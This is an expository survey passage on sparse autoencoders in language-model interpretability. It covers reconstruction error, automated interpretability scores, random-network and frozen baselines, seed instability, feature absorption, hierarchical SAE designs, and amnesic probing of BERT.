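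### Cutting word vectors down to ten entries

The trade-off looks weaker for single words. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) observed in *Sparser is better* that earlier work had made individual dimensions readable but not whole vectors. A person might understand each of several hundred active dimensions and still be unable to take in the list. The property-listing studies described earlier and experiments on memory both suggest a limit of roughly ten, so Guillot and colleagues aimed for ten active entries.

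One study used three kinds of word vector: ordinary word2vec, SPINE, and SINr, which finds groups of words that occur together and gives each group a dimension. It kept only the strongest entries of each vector, from 250 down to 10, and measured how well the similarities between vectors matched human ratings of word pairs.

Cutting the vectors to as few as about 50 entries barely changed the scores for word2vec and SPINE and raised SINr's, perhaps because the weak entries were mostly noise. At ten entries, all three scores dropped, word2vec's the most, but the methods kept a good part of their accuracy. Replacing every remaining value with 1 lowered the scores for SPINE and SINr a little, while word2vec's collapsed. Much of the information in the sparse vectors is therefore in *which* entries are active.

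The capacity calculation helps explain why words lose so little information in a sparse code. The larger of the two text collections had a vocabulary of 58,687 distinct words, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. The vectors had 8,454 entries, and a choice of ten of these conveys about 109 bits. This is far more than a vector needs to identify a word, even if it must also place similar words near each other.

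The title's claim that sparser is better goes further than the evidence. The team tested the vectors only on word similarity. On one standard set of word pairs, the readable vectors did worse than word2vec even before the team made them sparser, with correlations of 0.65 for SPINE and 0.66 for SINr, against 0.72 for word2vec. The team also assumed that people can make sense of a vector with few active entries. They illustrate this with examples and leave a test with human readers to future work.

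### How the error falls in large language models

A language model's residual stream has to hold everything that later layers will need from earlier ones, so a sparse code has more to lose there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how much, using SAEs on GPT-4 with up to 16 million latents. Their SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents. They divided the squared error by the error of always guessing the average vector, so an error of 0.25 corresponds to an explained variance of about 0.75. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, they fitted the formula

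$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, whereas the second does not contain $n$ at all. Putting numbers in gives these errors:

| Number of latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limit for ever larger dictionaries | 0.20 | 0.18 |

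With 128 active latents, making the dictionary sixteen times larger covered a little under half the distance to the limit. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$.

The limit comes from a curve fitted to SAEs of practical size, so it need not hold for infinitely large ones. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible vector could reconstruct all of them with $k = 1$. Gao and colleagues note that such a code would be unstructured and uninteresting, and the SPINE team had made a similar remark about a code with one dimension per word. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise, which dictionaries would learn extremely slowly.

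How serious an error of this size seems depends heavily on how it is measured. Replacing GPT-4's vectors with those rebuilt by the team's largest SAE made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage with that of setting the vectors to zero, and by that measure the same SAE preserves 98.2 percent of performance. The second figure sounds much better mainly because setting the vectors to zero wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

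Explained variance can also mislead. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. The SAEs missed roughly the same share of variance at all three places, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing either block's output. The team's explanation is that a single block adds only a little to the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

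They also found that wider SAEs rebuild vectors better with the same number of active latents. In feature splitting, several more specialized latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE. These latents may reduce the error by describing frequent combinations of features already in the dictionary, rather than by capturing new features.

### Error that comes from the training method

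Some of the loss has nothing to do with sparsity. The usual penalty on the sum of the activations makes an SAE underestimate them, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a vector has a component of size 2 along a single dictionary direction, and the penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.4$. The SAE chooses the activation $c$ that minimizes

$$(2 - c)^2 + 0.4\,c,$$

which is 1.8. The code is no sparser than it would be with $c = 2$, since one latent is active either way, but the rebuilt vector is now 10 percent too short.

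*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced SAEs in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first part. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, these SAEs removed the shrinkage and in typical settings needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

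Better reconstruction did not make the latents harder to read. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE most of them came from, scoring 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. The new SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 0.26, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues cautiously describe the two kinds as similar. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues. Still, if a better encoder can halve the number of active latents without making them harder to read, we can infer little from the losses of older SAEs about how much information a sparse code must lose.

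### What the remaining error contains

The remaining error matters more than random noise would, because much of it is predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) shows this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For nearly all the SAEs tested, a weighted sum of the original vector's entries predicts 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length. A matrix applied to the original vector predicts between 15 and 72 percent of the error vector itself, depending on the SAE.

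A missing feature would produce this kind of error. Suppose each vector has two entries, one for sentiment and one for tense, and an SAE has a latent for sentiment but none for tense. It reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0), so the error is (0, 1). For (−2, 1) the error is again (0, 1), and for (2, 0) it is zero. The error always equals the tense entry of the original vector, so a matrix that copies this entry predicts the error perfectly. An SAE with one more latent could remove the error.

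The part of the error that no matrix could predict, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. This part therefore probably does not consist of features that lacked a latent. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part failed to explain 59 percent of the variance, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small, but both are in the direction this hypothesis predicts.

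A better encoder did not help much either. Keeping an SAE's dictionary but using a slower method to search for the best code for each vector reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and hardly changed the unpredictable part. In some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank a little as dictionaries grew. Where it stayed constant, nobody knows whether it would remain so with dictionaries larger than those tested.

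Both parts of the error affect the model. When the team added either one back to the rebuilt vector, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Later layers therefore use the missing information. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so using a larger SAE may not help a researcher studying one of those tokens.

### When the wrong features give the better reconstruction

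Of two equally sparse codes, the one with the smaller error is not always better, though these comparisons mostly assume it is. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE with fewer active latents than the data have active features can reduce its error by learning the wrong features.

For example, suppose ten texts vary in two features, "legal" and "formal", which have directions at right angles and the value 1 when present. Seven texts are both legal and formal, one is only legal, one is only formal, and one is neither. The texts have 1.6 active features on average, but the SAE may use only one latent per text.

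- With the correct directions, (1, 0) for "legal" and (0, 1) for "formal", the SAE misses one feature in each of the seven mixed texts. The total squared error is 7.
- With the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), it rebuilds the seven mixed texts and the purely legal one exactly. It rebuilds the purely formal text as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 0.5.

The second dictionary has a far smaller error, although it has no latent for "formal" and its latent for "legal" does not activate on seven of the eight legal texts. If the SAE can use two latents per text, the correct dictionary has no error. The second dictionary still has an error on the purely formal text, because subtracting the legal part would require a negative activation.

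Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger version with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. They then trained an SAE with only 5 active latents and compared it with one that was given the correct dictionary and the same limit. The trained SAE had the lower squared error, 2.73 compared with 4.88, even though each of its latents mixed several features. A researcher who compared the two on the standard plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

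In a smaller test, latents also acquired a *negative* component of features that tended to be absent when their own feature was present. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. The effects of training with too few active latents are also hard to undo. Many latents stayed wrong when the team started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to the correct 11, but the SAE learned the correct features when they started at 20 and lowered it to 11.

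Nobody knows the correct number of active features in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the dictionary. If latents mix the same features, their directions become more alike, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions should be lowest near the correct L0. This held in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the cosine rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes that use only a few latents also worked best around that L0. Many SAEs released by other researchers have an L0 below 100.

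The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from artificial data, where the features are built to be linear and at right angles. In one Gemma layer the cosine is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the team recommends the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

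If the right number of active entries is anywhere near 200, a vector will be hard to read as a short list. Guillot and colleagues aimed for ten because a person can hold about that many in mind. A code with 200 may have better latents that can each be named, but no one can take in 200 names for every token of a text.

### Training one code for several levels of sparsity

One response is to train a code that people can shorten when they want to read it and lengthen when they want accuracy. Ordinary SAEs do not allow this. Gao and colleagues found that if an SAE trained to keep the $k$ largest latents keeps slightly more afterwards, its error falls a little further, but if it keeps many more, the error rises substantially. They prevented this rise by training on the sum of the losses at $k$ and $4k$, with a smaller weight on the second. This slightly increased the error at $k$ itself.

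Balagansky and colleagues generalized this in a method called HierarchicalTopK. It rebuilds the vector from the strongest latent alone, then from the strongest two, and so on up to a maximum $K$, and it averages the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \|z - \hat z_j\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_j$ is the vector rebuilt from the $j$ strongest latents. Imagine two SAEs that both rebuild a vector perfectly with three latents. With one latent and with two, the first has errors of 5 and 1, and the second has errors of 9 and 6. Ordinary training with $k = 3$ has no reason to prefer either. The averaged loss is 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so it favours the SAE whose strongest latents do most of the work.

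This takes almost no extra computation, because each reconstruction adds just one term to the previous one. Computing the error only at every eighth step worked just as well. On Gemma-2 2B, a single SAE with $K = 128$ matched or beat SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 or 128 active latents. Its automated interpretability score was nearly the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas ordinary SAEs tended to become less interpretable as they became less sparse. The team tested only one language model and had no human raters.

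It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Most of the terms in the averaged loss train the SAE to do well with very few latents, which is the condition under which their artificial SAEs learned mixtures. The interpretability test might not detect such mixtures. In that test, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active, describes the latent, and uses the description to predict where else it is active. A latent for texts that are both legal and formal would pass easily, because "formal legal writing" accurately describes when it is active. Checking whether HierarchicalTopK mixes features would require data in which the true features are known, as in the artificial models.

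## Whether readable features belong to the model or to the method

A readable feature helps explain a language model only if it depends on what that model has learned. Researchers have tested this by making part of the procedure random. Some train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on networks with random weights, some fix part of the SAE at random values, and some train the same SAE from different random starting points. If the features belong to the model, they should disappear when the model or the SAE's dictionary is random, and reappear when researchers retrain the SAE.

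An SAE can have millions of latents, far more than people can read, so most of these tests rely on an automated score.

### How a language model scores a latent

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of the score. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received up to 15 texts with the highest activations and wrote a short description such as "sentiment terms". A second copy, the judge, read the description and predicted whether the latent is active on each of 100 texts. These were 50 texts on which the latent is active, at various strengths, and 50 random texts on which it is not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. If the judge is right on 44 of the first 50 texts and 46 of the other 50, the score is 0.90.

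The judge can introduce its own errors. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, object that its answers vary from run to run and may be biased, and they propose a score that doesn't use a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. For each pair, they find the latent whose average activation differs most between the two stories and the latent that departs furthest from its usual level. They add these two differences and subtract a penalty for codes with many active latents. The resulting score ranks 77 percent of pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench, a standard benchmark that uses a judge. But they chose the size of the penalty to maximize this agreement, and without the penalty it is 70 percent. They also treat the judge's scores as the truth, so their results can't show whether those scores measure the right thing.

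### What a high score can hide

Weak activations are often harder to interpret than strong ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that is mainly active on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A description based on the strongest activations will mention only time. Whether this lowers the description's score depends on how many weakly activating texts the researchers include in the test.

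The score also barely reflects the cases that a latent misses. Suppose that one text in a hundred mentions dogs and that a "dog" latent is active on only half of these. About one in 200 of the texts on which it is inactive then mentions a dog. If researchers draw 50 of these inactive texts at random, the sample has only about a one in five chance of including any that mention a dog. The latent can therefore score close to 1 even though a search that relied on it would miss half the texts that mention dogs.

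In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also pointed out that researchers usually average the score over latents, so a latent active on half of all tokens counts no more than one active on one token in a million. They imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect a particular pair of words, while a small group of unreadable latents does nearly all the reconstruction.

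For example, let 9,900 latents have a score of 1 and each be active on one token in 100,000, and let another 100 have a score of 0.5 and each be active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.995. On a typical token, however, about 50 of the unreadable latents are active and usually none of the readable ones. Weighting each score by how often its latent is active gives

$$\frac{9900 \times 0.00001 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{9900 \times 0.00001 + 100 \times 0.5} \approx 0.50.$$

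Smith and colleagues found a milder form of this in real SAEs, where the most frequently active latents tended to be the least interpretable. Plain averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern across types of SAE, but weighted averages fell for nearly all types as more latents were active per token.

A penalty on L0 does nothing to discourage frequently active latents, because it depends only on the total number of activations. Two latents that are each active on 5 percent of tokens incur the same penalty as one at 9.9 percent and another at 0.1 percent. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This largely eliminated latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens and only slightly worsened reconstruction. They were not sure it was an improvement, because the frequent latents may mean something that nobody has worked out, or training may have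 split each of them into several rarer latents that are just as unreadable.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The score might still be good enough to distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams of several versions of each model:

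- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- a model in which they had replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that "dog" looked different each time it occurred.

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote and judged descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. In the main test, called fuzzing, the model sees a text with individual tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. This is stricter than judging whole texts, where "numbers" could pass as a description of a latent that is active only on the last digit of a number.

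The control scored near chance, and in many settings the random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. In the smallest models, the random networks still scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but in the largest models their results overlapped. Explained variance was also often similar for random and trained networks.

How can a network that has learned nothing have readable features? One reason may be that language is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most texts. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is the sparse code. If the layer multiplies by a random matrix $W$, its output is

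$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the code $z$ the same, so a sparse method may be able to find $z$ after the layer as well as before. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with such steps could make its inputs look even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in a full transformer.

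They also measured the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which revealed a difference that the scores had missed. A latent that is active only on "lion" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. Latents that respond to single words are easy to describe, so they get high scores whether or not the model has learned anything. But high entropy alone does not show abstraction, since entropy was also high in the control, whose latents had little but noise to respond to.

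The team concedes that an SAE on a random network may accurately describe the simple things such a network does, and it does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. It mentions an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. The team suggests that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are. If so, the game records contain less readable structure that a random network could pass on.

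### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues tested the method, starting with artificial data whose true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data vector from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per vector, so a wrong L0 cannot explain the SAEs' failures.

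The team compared four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some vectors get more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. The team measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the nearest dictionary direction.

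When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a cosine above 0.8 with only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

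The team thinks TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for other solutions. Two SAEs with the same explained variance can differ widely in how many true features they recover. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK was again the best of the four.

The artificial vectors have one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs the team trained on Gemma-2 2B had about 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every fourteen. If the features in a real model are spread this thinly, they may be easier to recover than the artificial ones. The team argues that correlations between real features would instead make them harder to recover.

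### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could not learn properly. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder can still learn when to use each of them.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and stay fixed, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. Only the activation thresholds and the dictionary are trained.
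- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The team tested the latents on interpretability, probing and editing. For probing, they chose the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other texts, and trained a classifier on it. For editing, they replaced latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

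These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. Some latents of the Soft-Frozen SAE had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness. Even with a Frozen Encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

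The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, which is the Frozen Decoder for probing (0.69) and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing (0.73). No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every test. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison uses only three training runs, so differences that were not significant may still be real.

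In some editing tests, the baselines nearly match the trained SAEs because neither can edit much, so these close results mean very little. An edit that does nothing still preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. One frozen SAE on Llama scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing.

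The Soft-Frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. The team calculates that there is practically no chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. That rules out a close match, but a latent can still move a long way towards a feature. Let $w$ be its starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. Then the direction

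$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

also has length one and satisfies the constraint, and it has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The Soft-Frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's features. With a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.31, and the editing score falls only to 0.68.

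The Frozen Decoder is a purer test of whether the dictionary matters. It does much worse than a trained SAE on reconstruction and editing. It does nearly as well on probing, perhaps because its encoder is trained. The team also notes that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

Because the baselines score almost as well as trained SAEs, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. A trained SAE may still contain many of them, and the team calls its findings a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. It recommends that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it, preferably with several random starts, and report the gap on each metric.

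### Different features from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model and the method fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then matched latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

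Only 42 percent of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30 percent were shared. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also had good descriptions. One unshared latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a score of 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

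Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with larger dictionaries overlap less. This is evidence against the view that the model has a long list of features and each SAE finds a different part of it, because if each SAE drew its latents at random from one fixed list, larger dictionaries should overlap more. The evidence is not decisive, since larger dictionaries may also include more rare features, which are harder to learn reliably. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

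How much SAEs disagree depends on their design. SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of activations agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 found that they shared over 90 percent of their latents. TopK was the best design on artificial data, so a design that finds the right features in artificial data is not guaranteed to find stable features in a language model.

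Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give defenders a better reply. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

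Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable latents also tended to track superficial properties. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9 percent of their automated descriptions and 11.3 percent of those for stable latents, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1 and 32.0 percent, respectively.

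The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space. This is a local version of the rotation problem that sparsity was meant to solve. Within that part of the space, several sets of axes seem to work about equally well, and the random start determines which one the SAE learns. However, the shared part has an effective dimension of roughly 60 percent of the whole space, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction much.

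The same team pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the ones that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed the vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE. People can therefore choose stable latents with little loss of reconstruction accuracy, at least in this model. But a feature that recurs in every run could come from something the runs share, such as the training objective or the text.

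### Why there may be no correct dictionary size

The number of latents, which the researcher chooses, also affects which features the SAE finds. Suppose a model's vectors for various texts are sums of a direction for the language and a direction for the topic, with 20 languages and 30 topics. An SAE with 50 latents can have one for each language and one for each topic, so that two are active on every text. An SAE with 600 latents can have one for each combination, such as "French poetry", so that only one is active on every text. Both SAEs reconstruct the vectors perfectly. The larger one is sparser but needs twelve times as many latents.

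Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE latents are not "canonical" units of analysis. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask's team showed that features vary with dictionary size and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose mention the related findings that features split in larger SAEs and that a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, can break a latent into further parts. So a latent that looks like a basic unit in one dictionary may be a compound in another.

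Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a canonical set of concepts, and are unsure that one exists. In a comment on their post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks grants that SAEs may be "just" a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and says he had always treated them that way. He thinks the people who need to revise their views substantially are those who hoped to show that a model is safe by checking an exhaustive list of its features.

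### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent for a general property stays inactive in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific latent is active instead. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Chanin and colleagues, who described the effect in 2024. One latent is active on words that start with L, but it may be inactive on "lion" because another latent is active on that token.

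The usual sparsity penalty favors this. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with L" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about lions, so the vector for "lion" is (1, 1).

- With one latent for each direction, both are active with value 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.20.
- If the lion latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is 0.14.

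A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild the model's vector for "lion" exactly in two ways. It can use separate "lion" and "starts with L" latents, or a single "lion" latent that includes the L direction. Training favors the single latent because fewer latents are active. Since "lion" always starts with L, combining the two never increases the loss. This effect, called absorption, can happen even if the dictionary has room for every feature. It clearly comes from the method, since the model's own vector for "lion" contains the L direction at full strength.

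Someone who trusts the latents' names would conclude that the model failed to detect the first letter of "lion". The automated score is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a random sample of texts will rarely include the few words that the general latent misses.

### Dictionaries with levels

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption with dictionaries nested inside one another. The smallest set of latents has to reconstruct the vector on its own, and so does each larger set, which includes the smaller ones. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with L" but none for "lion", the L latent has to be active on "lion" to keep that dictionary's error low, even if a larger dictionary has a "lion" latent.

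Smith and colleagues call Matryoshka SAEs an incremental change that seems to have made substantial progress on absorption. But on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, they were among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Those features were independent of one another and had no hierarchy, so the test could not show the design's main advantage. Still, fixing absorption evidently does not guarantee that an SAE finds the right features in general.

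Cao and colleagues make the hierarchy explicit. Their Tree SAE assigns specific latents to more general parent latents, and a child can be active only if its parent is:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is active on } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the "lion" latent is a child of the "starts with L" latent, the parent can no longer be inactive while the child is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the vector as well as they can without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically assigns new parents to latents that have stopped activating.

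The team found that it is not enough for a parent to be active whenever its child is. By that standard, the latent for words about time counts as a parent of one for political words, because it is weakly active on them. An unreadable latent that is active on 20 percent of tokens appears to be the parent of many unrelated latents. They therefore added a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction $d^*$ of the child's concept, and compare it with the dictionary directions of the child, $d_c$, and the parent, $d_p$:

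$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p).$$

The score is high only if both directions point towards the concept. The latent for time scores low as a parent of the political latent and high as a parent of latents for particular kinds of time expression. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs find many more coherent pairs than earlier designs and match or beat them on absorption, splitting and reconstruction.

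A tree may not be the right shape for a model's concepts. Each latent is assigned to a single parent, but "lion" names an animal and also starts with L. If "lion" belongs to the branch for animals, the rule does not require the L latent to be active on it. A Tree SAE will also arrange its latents in a tree whatever network it is trained on. To show that the hierarchy comes from the model, researchers would have to train a Tree SAE on a network with random weights and find that most of the coherent parent-child pairs are gone.

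## Whether the model uses what can be read

A feature can be easy to read and reappear in every training run without affecting the output. To find out whether a deep network uses it, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes.

### How the test works

1. Collect vectors from one layer and find a direction $w$, of length one, along which people can read the property. It may come from a probe, an SAE or another method.
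2. Change the vectors. Subtracting $(w \cdot h)\,w$ from a vector $h$ removes whatever lies along $w$, and adding $\alpha w$ strengthens it by a chosen amount $\alpha$.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed vectors and record the output.
4. Repeat the last two steps with a random change of the same size, and compare the results.

The effect of removing meaningful directions has to be compared with that of removing random ones, because almost any large change harms a model. This random baseline is harder to beat when more directions are removed. Suppose the output is a weighted sum $g \cdot h$ of the entries of a representation $h$. A change of length $r$ along $g$ moves the output by $r\|g\|$, and a random change of the same length in $d$ dimensions typically moves it by $r\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 48 and a random change has about a fiftieth of the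 largest possible effect. A single meaningful direction will easily have a larger effect than that, but removing hundreds of random directions destroys a lot of what the model needs.

Removing a direction and adding it also test different things. If removing it harms the output, the output depended on something along that direction. Adding it may make the model write about dogs, which shows that the direction can produce that effect, but the model may not normally rely on it.

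### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's final vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions carry the same information, so they trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For twelve coarse parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

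BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent. It was this high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
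| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not make BERT's predictions any worse. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the team suggests, but the last step evidently does not depend on them.

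Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the effect of removal, but this is weaker evidence. The rank correlation is below 0.1 in absolute value, but the loss of accuracy follows the number of removed directions exactly. If the effect is measured as the extra loss compared with random removal, its rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6. Neither figure means much because the comparison covers only six properties, and the team declines to rank the properties by importance because it removed different amounts for each.

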